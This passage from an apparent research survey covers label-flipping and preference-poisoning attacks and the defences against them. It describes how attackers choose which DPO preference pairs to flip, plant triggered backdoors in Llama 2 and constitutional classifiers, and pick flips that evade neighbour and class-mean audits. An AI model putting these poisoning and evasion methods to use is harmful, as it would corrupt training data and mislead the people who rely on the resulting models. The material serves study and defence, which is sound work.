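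The layer at which the model's features switched from the right answer to the wrong one varied between questions. When the researchers taught a model that tigers are the fastest animals, its features favoured "cheetah" until about layer 26 and then switched sharply to "tiger". When they taught it that the striped relative of the horse is the okapi, the features switched to "okapi" as early as layer 9. These are single cases, and such differences in the middle layers averaged out across the 52 questions.

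Churina and colleagues report larger shifts for common, concrete facts than for specialised or time-specific ones. Some questions were among the most or least reliable across several model sizes and poisoning rates, so the differences are probably not all chance. But the researchers used only one wrong answer per question and chose them all to be plausible, so their results can't show whether a more distant wrong answer would have been harder to teach or would have changed different layers.

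### Choosing which preferences to flip

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to train a model on preferences. Let $y_w$ be the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. DPO compares the trained model $\pi$ with a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and uses the loss

$$\ell=-\log\sigma(z),\qquad z=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right],$$

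where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Flipping the label swaps the two answers, which changes the sign of $z$.

*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of ways to choose which preference labels to flip, using language models with about 7 billion parameters. One method trains a model on clean preferences, then flips the pairs with the largest $z$. The clean model has moved most strongly towards the correct answer on these pairs, so flipping their labels produces the largest loss. This method is similar to the least-likely rule, except that it selects examples instead of classes.

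Without a trigger, flipping 25% of the pairs chosen this way had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. The researchers also ran backdoor attacks on Llama 2, adding a trigger to the poisoned prompts, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the responses from 1 to 5. After five epochs with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, the average rating was 3.42 when the pairs were selected using $z$ and 2.26 when they were selected at random. Selecting pairs by gradient direction worked better than random selection but worse than using $z$.

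The best pairs depended heavily on the reference model. Mistral and Gemma shared only 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An attacker who selects pairs with the wrong model could lose much of the advantage.

Later work explains part of the effect through the distance between the two answers. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse a simple model that scores each answer linearly from fixed features $\psi(x,y)$. Flipping a pair changes its gradient by

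$$\beta\,\big(\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)\big),$$

whatever the model's current parameters are. Swapping two nearly identical answers therefore does little, while swapping two very different ones gives the model a large push. An attacker with a particular target model in mind also needs the pushes to point in the right direction, and the paper gives algorithms for finding such a set. Its tests checked whether the algorithms could recover a set of flips that the researchers had planted, which doesn't show how much better those flips were than random ones.

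*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) compares ways of choosing which preference labels to flip. Yang, Xu and Lai flipped 48,000 of 160,000 preferences (30%) and measured how far the model's probabilities for 100 candidate answers diverged from those of a model trained on clean labels. The divergence was 0.041 when they flipped random pairs and 0.155 when they flipped the pairs whose answers were farthest apart. Flips chosen to push the model towards a particular target moved its parameters farther than flips of the most distant pairs did (30.7 compared with 25.2).

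Removing the 30% of pairs with the most distant answers reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This removed every flipped pair, so the remaining 0.018 is the effect of losing those preferences. Most of the damage therefore came from the wrong labels, not from the loss of correct ones. When the flips were random, the same removal only reduced the divergence from 0.041 to 0.039.

These results suggest that far mistakes work better for an attacker who wants to disturb the model, but the experiment used fixed text features, not a full language model. It also compared distant pairs only with random ones and didn't test the most similar pairs. A larger divergence doesn't necessarily mean worse answers, either.

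*DPOison-VL* (2026) studies what it calls clean preference poisoning of models that handle images and text. It scores poisoned examples by how much they are expected to reduce the model's preference for the target answer. The highest-scoring examples reduced that preference most, random ones reduced it less, and the lowest-scoring ones left it much higher. This result supports choosing examples by their expected effect rather than by distance alone.

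An attacker can also choose which preference comparisons to corrupt by topic. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack that finds comparisons about a chosen topic and flips some or all of their labels. This concentrates the wrong labels among similar examples. In several image experiments, wrong labels concentrated this way did more damage than scattered ones.

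Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, found that a small, roughly constant number of examples with wrong safe/unsafe labels was enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the dataset. The poisoning rate needed therefore falls as the dataset grows.

### Near and far with all else equal

Apart from one recent paper with a promising design, none of these studies compares near and far wrong answers while keeping everything else equal. Such a test would use the same questions, keep the answers the same in length and style, and vary only how wrong they are. It would be the language-model counterpart of the experiment with near and far pairs of image classes.

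The exception is *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which concerns training language models against their own beliefs. It starts with worked school maths solutions that reach a wrong answer, and has a model rewrite them to be more wrong but still fluent and confident. A rating scale separates solutions with one faulty step from those that are nonsense throughout. Comparing models trained on solutions with different ratings would give a cleaner test than OpenAI's comparison, because the tone stays much the same. However, the worse solutions also contain more errors, so distance would not be the only difference.

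## Which wrong labels can be detected

A wrong label is usually harder to detect when the labelled class is similar to the true one. Most detection methods compare an example with its neighbours, with the average of its labelled class or with a model's predictions. A dog labelled "cat" stands out less in these comparisons than a truck labelled "deer". Detection also depends on how many similar examples the attacker mislabels, and on whether the defender's features come from a model that learned the poisoned labels.

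### Correcting labels by a vote of the neighbours

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* proposes a simple defence. For each training example, the defender finds the $k$ other examples most similar to it and counts their labels. If the most common label makes up at least a fraction $\eta$ of these labels, with $\eta$ between 0.5 and 1, the example takes that label. Otherwise it keeps its own. The defender can repeat the procedure until no labels change.

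The table shows four dog photographs with $k=5$ and $\eta=0.6$.

| Photograph | Supplied label | Neighbours' labels | Label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | cat | 5 dog | dog (corrected) |
| Dog that resembles a cat | cat | 2 dog, 3 cat | cat (missed) |
| Dog that resembles a cat | dog | 2 dog, 3 cat | cat (new error) |
| Typical dog among other flipped dogs | cat | 1 dog, 4 cat | cat (missed) |

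The method assumes that an aggressive attacker flips examples far from the decision boundary, where the neighbours agree on the correct label. Where classes overlap, the neighbours' vote misses flips and also changes some correct labels. According to the paper, these new errors should affect both classes about equally and so do little harm. But if an attacker only relabels dogs as cats, the missed flips all bias the model towards labelling dogs as cats.

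The experiments used linear classifiers on three two-class datasets, with 100 training examples each. Flipping 20% of the labels, chosen by optimisation, multiplied the error rate by 2.8 on breast-cancer data, 6.0 on handwritten ones and sevens, and 4.5 on spam. Relabelling brought the error back to about its level without the attack on the cancer and spam data, and close to it on the digits. The defender needed a small trusted dataset to choose $k$.

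These tests used only two classes, so they can't show whether repeating a single wrong label helps an attacker evade the vote, but a short calculation shows that it can help. Suppose the attacker relabels a random 30% of dogs, and every dog's five neighbours are also dogs. At least three of the five have the correct label 84% of the time. If every wrong label is "cat", the other 16% of dogs all end up labelled "cat", including many that were labelled correctly. One round of voting therefore lowers the share of wrong labels from 30% to 16%. If the wrong labels are spread over nine classes, three neighbours rarely share the same one, so correctly labelled dogs nearly always keep their labels and the share of wrong labels falls to 5%.

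### What honest mistakes look like

An attacker might also hide flipped labels among the mistakes that annotators make anyway. To build the CIFAR-10N dataset, Wei and colleagues had each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images labelled by three paid workers. About 18% of individual labels were wrong, and a majority vote reduced this to 9%. At least one worker was wrong on 40.2% of images, but all three gave the same wrong label on only about 0.5%. Collecting several labels per image thus protects well against a lone dishonest worker, but not against a group that colludes.

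Workers most often confused trucks with automobiles, and most of their other mistakes were between animals. The remaining confusions were rare and fairly evenly spread. Workers labelled trucks as automobiles, and deer as horses, more often than the reverse. On CIFAR-100, they labelled about 20% of snakes as worms and about 20% of worms as snakes, and the most common label for pine trees, shrews and streetcars was wrong.

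Nearest-class flips therefore resemble honest mistakes in their choice of class. Relabelling trucks as automobiles copies the most common human error. The next-index rule instead relabels trucks as airplanes, a mistake workers rarely made.

Flipped labels look less like human mistakes when the attacker picks images at random. Wei and colleagues divided each class into five clusters of similar images and found that the wrong labels differed between clusters far more than chance would explain. Workers made mistakes on particular kinds of image, whereas random flips from truck to automobile would include many obvious trucks. To imitate human mistakes closely, an attacker would have to flip ambiguous images, each to the class it most resembles.

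Such flips can still do harm. Wei and colleagues trained a network on a version of the dataset that uses a wrong label wherever any worker gave one. The network reached 77.7% accuracy, 9 points lower than with training on artificial errors that had the same class-to-class rates but were assigned without regard to the image.

In *ProcSim*, Barbany, Lin and colleagues (2023) imitate plausible labeling mistakes on datasets with many fine-grained classes. They arrange the class names in a tree using WordNet, a database of word meanings, and replace a label with a random class from the same small branch, such as a related species of bird. They expect these errors to be harder to spot than uniformly random ones.

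### Features that have learned the wrong labels

A defender who uses a model to find wrong labels in its own training data relies on features that those labels helped shape. During training, the model may learn to give a dog image labelled "cat" features similar to those of cat images. The image's nearest neighbours are then also labelled "cat", so a vote among their labels agrees with the wrong label.

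Li and colleagues, whose fine-tuned vision transformer moved mislabelled images in this way, measured how often its predictions disagreed with the labels. On CIFAR-10N with 39.4% of labels wrong, the predictions disagreed with 39.5% of the labels after two epochs but with only 0.6% after 40. A defender who counted disagreements at the end of training would have judged the data almost clean.

Their own method looks at gradients instead. For an example with label $y$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters is

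$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_\theta\Big(z_y-\sum_{c\ne y} r_c z_c\Big),\qquad r_c=\frac{p_c}{1-p_y},$$

where $z_c$ are the class scores and the weights $r_c$ stay fixed in the derivative. As the model fits the label, $1-p_y$ shrinks towards zero. Li and colleagues remove this factor by taking the gradient's absolute values and scaling them to add up to one. What remains is a pattern of which parameters the example would change most. They compare this pattern with the average pattern of each class, try the closest other class as the label, and flag the example if the new label fits better.

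After 40 epochs, this method flagged 28.9% of the examples in the same dataset, and nearly all of the flagged labels were wrong. Its AUC for telling wrong labels from correct ones was 0.94–0.96, compared with 0.73–0.76 for the loss.

It still missed a larger share of the errors between similar classes than between dissimilar ones. On CIFAR-100 with human labels, it found 28% of the errors within a family of classes and 54% of those between families. In a test with 1,000 classes, it found 49% of labels changed to a related species and 97% of those changed to a random one.

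The defender can also avoid the circularity by using features from a model that never saw the suspect labels. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2021) applies a neighbour vote to features from pretrained or self-supervised models. A self-supervised model learns from the images alone, for example by matching two altered copies of the same photograph.

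Zhu and colleagues also rank examples by how well the neighbours support each label. Suppose 40% of one photograph's neighbours share its label and 60% have another, while 34% of a second photograph's neighbours share its label and 33% have each of two others. Ranking by the raw share would make the second more suspicious, although its label is the most common among its neighbours. The researchers divide each share by the length of the vector of all the shares. This gives 0.55 for the first photograph and 0.59 for the second, so the first ranks as more suspicious.

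Overlapping classes remain a problem even with separate features, because the vote relies on similar examples having the same true class. That holds less often for dogs and cats than for trucks and deer.

### An audit of label-only backdoors

Dey and Islam measured how much the choice of features matters for detecting FLIP, the backdoor attack that only changes labels. They kept the 1,500 flips and the detection methods the same, but used four sets of features:

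- features from a ResNet-32 trained on the poisoned labels
- features from the same kind of network trained on clean labels, as a control that no real defender would have
- features from a small and a large version of DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels

They scored every example in four ways. The first is the share of its 20 nearest neighbours with a different label. The second subtracts its similarity to neighbours with its own label from its similarity to neighbours with the best competing label. The third compares its features $f_i$ with the class means $\mu_c$, computed from the supplied labels and scaled to length one:

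$$s_i=\max_c\, f_i\cdot\mu_c-f_i\cdot\mu_{y_i}.$$

The fourth first recalculates each class mean without the 20% of examples farthest from it, because flipped examples distort the mean of the class they join, and then does the same.

The table shows the average precision of each method, first for truck to deer and then for dog to cat. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.03 because 3% of the labels are wrong.

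| Method | Poisoned network | Clean network | DINOv2, small | DINOv2, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours that disagree | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.97 / 0.86 | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.74 / 0.52 |
| Neighbour similarity | 0.25 / 0.05 | 0.97 / 0.88 | 0.63 / 0.42 | 0.75 / 0.59 |
| Class means | 0.22 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.85 |
| Trimmed class means | 0.27 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.73 | 0.99 / 0.87 |

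With the poisoned network's features, detection of the dog-to-cat flips was barely better than guessing. The first method's AUC for these flips was 0.546 with those features, 0.967 with the small DINOv2's and 0.995 with the clean network's. The clean network had the same design as the poisoned one, so the poor results come from learning the wrong labels, not from the type of network.

With DINOv2, flips between similar classes were harder to find. When trimmed class means caught 90% of the flips, they also flagged 69 correctly labelled images for truck to deer and 2,082 for dog to cat. Average precision also fell as more flips could blend in with the surrounding images. It was 0.98 for truck to deer, where no flips could blend in, 0.79 for both automobile to truck and cat to dog, and 0.73 for dog to cat.

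Features from a separate network don't help every detection method. Activation clustering ignores labels within a class and looks for a distinct group of images. When dogs were labeled as cats, its AUC within the cat class was 0.903 on the poisoned network's features but 0.122 on DINOv2's, because training on the poisoned labels had created the group that the method looks for.

### Why one source or target class is a risky assumption

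FLIP's label flips need not all start in one class or all end in one, so a defender who checks only one class to save effort may miss some. In the truck-to-deer attack, checking only the images labelled deer would miss almost a fifth of the flips, and checking only the images of trucks would miss more than an eighth.

For dog to cat, checking only the images labelled cat would cover nearly every flip. Dey and Islam show that knowing the target class helps SPECTRE, a defence that looks for unusual directions in each class's features. Deleting the 2,728 most suspicious images across all classes caught 23% of the flips, while deleting the same number from the cat class alone caught 81%. A real defender doesn't know which class to search, or whether searching one class is enough.

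### Retraining on what remains

Dey and Islam also deleted the suspicious images and trained new networks on the rest. SPECTRE used the poisoned network's features and removed 20% of every class. The trimmed class means used features from the small DINOv2 instead.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
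| truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| truck to deer | Trimmed class means | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| dog to cat | Trimmed class means | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

Clean models already classify 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats, so about 18 percentage points of the remaining dog-to-cat success come from the attack. The other two pairs of similar classes ended with success rates of 24.4% and 24.6%, although they had far fewer flipped labels that could blend in. Truck to deer was the only dissimilar pair tested, so the comparison between similar and dissimilar classes depends on a single case.

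Detectors with a higher AUC didn't always produce safer models. Confident learning, a standard method that compares labels with a classifier's predictions on held-out examples, had a slightly higher AUC than trimmed class means on dog to cat (0.959 against 0.951). But when each method was used to delete the same number of images, attack success was 67.3% with confident learning and 25.7% with trimmed class means. AUC depends on how all the images are ranked, while deletion removes only the few per cent ranked most suspicious.

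Attackers who know the audit can choose flips that it scores as harmless. When such an attacker relabelled dogs as cats, the class-mean audit found only 1.4% of the flips, while counting neighbours with disagreeing labels found 58.5%. The cruder neighbour count is harder to evade because fewer flips score low on it. At one strict limit, only 5 flips had a low enough neighbour score to pass, compared with 579 for the class-mean score.

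Evading detection reduced attack success much more when the target class was dissimilar. Dey and Islam let the truck-to-deer attacker relabel an image only if at least 10% of its neighbours were labelled deer. Only eight trucks have that many deer neighbours, and attack success fell from 99.9% to 1.7%. For dog to cat, success declined gradually as the limit became stricter. An attacker who expects an audit therefore has a strong reason to choose a similar class, even though dissimilar pairs worked equally well without an audit.

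All these results come from CIFAR-10, whose images are similar to those DINOv2 was trained on. A nearest-neighbour vote on DINOv2's features classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Dey and Islam did not test medical scans or satellite images, which might form less distinct groups.

### Opposing gradients in federated learning

In federated learning, the server has no access to the training examples, so it has to look for signs of wrong labels in the participants' updates. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) shows that relabelling one class as another clearly affects the updates to the model's last layer.

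The gradient of the loss with respect to the score of class $c$ is $p_c-1$ if $c$ is the label and $p_c$ otherwise. Suppose the shared model gives a dog photograph a 70% probability of being a dog and 20% of being a cat. With the correct label, the gradients are $-0.3$ for dog and $0.2$ for cat. With the label "cat", they are $0.7$ and $-0.8$. The wrong label reverses the signs for these two classes and doesn't change the gradients for the other eight.

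This signal is easy to miss in a full update. Jebreel and colleagues had one participant train a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, first on correct labels and then with cats relabelled as dogs. The two full updates differed in direction by only 0.4 degrees. In the last layer, they differed by 115 degrees for the cat and dog weights and by 18 degrees for the other classes' weights.

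One defence against label flipping in federated learning finds the two classes with the largest last-layer gradients, summed over all participants, and splits the participants into two groups by their gradients for those classes. It then excludes the group that is smaller or more uniform, since attackers with the same goal send similar updates. The defence withstood up to half of the participants relabelling dogs as cats in CIFAR-10 or 7s as 1s in a set of handwritten digits. When each participant had only one class of digit, the defence needed a different way of grouping participants.

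Examining two classes suits an attack with one source class and one target class. The next-index rule would change the gradients of all ten classes, and random wrong labels would spread the signal over many target classes. Similarity could matter too, because honest participants' gradients also vary more for classes that the model still confuses. An attacker who used Sun and colleagues' rule of picking the wrong class with the smallest last-layer gradient would weaken the signal further. Jebreel and colleagues tested two image pairs, both of similar-looking classes, and a relabelling of positive film reviews as negative, which offered no other target class, so their results can't show how much easier a dissimilar target would be to detect.

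### Checking accuracy class by class

Participants can also report how well the shared model predicts their own labels. Flipped labels lower this accuracy, but so does honest data from difficult classes. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, correct for the difference. Each participant reports the number of examples and correct predictions for every class, and the server combines these reports to estimate the accuracy $\hat A_k$ on each class $k$. For participant $j$, with overall accuracy $a_j$ and a share $\pi_{jk}$ of examples labelled $k$, it computes

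$$r_j=a_j-\sum_k\pi_{jk}\hat A_k.$$

If the model recognises 60% of cats and 90% of trucks, a participant with equal numbers of each should report 75% accuracy. A much lower figure is suspicious. The server lowers the weight of participants whose accuracy stays well below the expected figure and eventually excludes them. Because attackers could report false accuracies, the server also checks whether each last-layer update points in roughly the same direction as the others.

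Rahman and colleagues tested attackers who swapped labels within pairs of consecutive classes, such as bird and cat. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 8 attackers among 20 participants, over three runs. "Skew" means participants hold different mixes of classes.

| Setting | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, AntiFLipper | Attackers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate skew | 44.2% | 72.0% | 24 of 24 |
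| Moderate skew, only 25% of labels flipped | 73.6% | 72.1% | 24 of 24 |
| Moderate skew, false reports | 44.2% | 72.0% | 24 of 24 |
| Strong skew | 43.8% | 49.1% | 23 of 24 |
| Strong skew, false reports | 43.8% | 43.1% | 1 of 24 |

When the mix of classes was moderately skewed across participants, the defence excluded no honest participants. LFighter, an output-layer defence from Jebreel's group, found all the attackers when everyone had the same mix, but only 46% of them under moderate skew. When attackers flipped only a quarter of their labels, AntiFLipper found them, but excluding them also removed their correctly labelled data, which slightly lowered accuracy.

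The wrong class affects how visible an attacker is. If an attacker relabels all of class $k$ as class $t$ and reports honestly, the expected shortfall on those examples is

$$A_t-C_{kt},$$

where $A_t$ is the model's accuracy on class $t$ and $C_{kt}$ is how often it mistakes $k$ for $t$. Suppose the model recognises 70% of cats and mistakes 20% of dogs for cats. Relabelling dogs as cats then causes a shortfall of 50 points. If it recognises 80% of deer and almost never mistakes trucks for them, relabelling trucks as deer causes a shortfall of about 80 points. Rahman and colleagues didn't compare similar and dissimilar pairs, but their formula predicts that similar ones take longer to detect.

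Detection fails under strong skew for a different reason. When attackers hold most of a class's examples, their own reports largely determine the class's estimated accuracy, so a low result looks normal. Checking update directions doesn't help much either, because honest participants with very different data also send very different updates.
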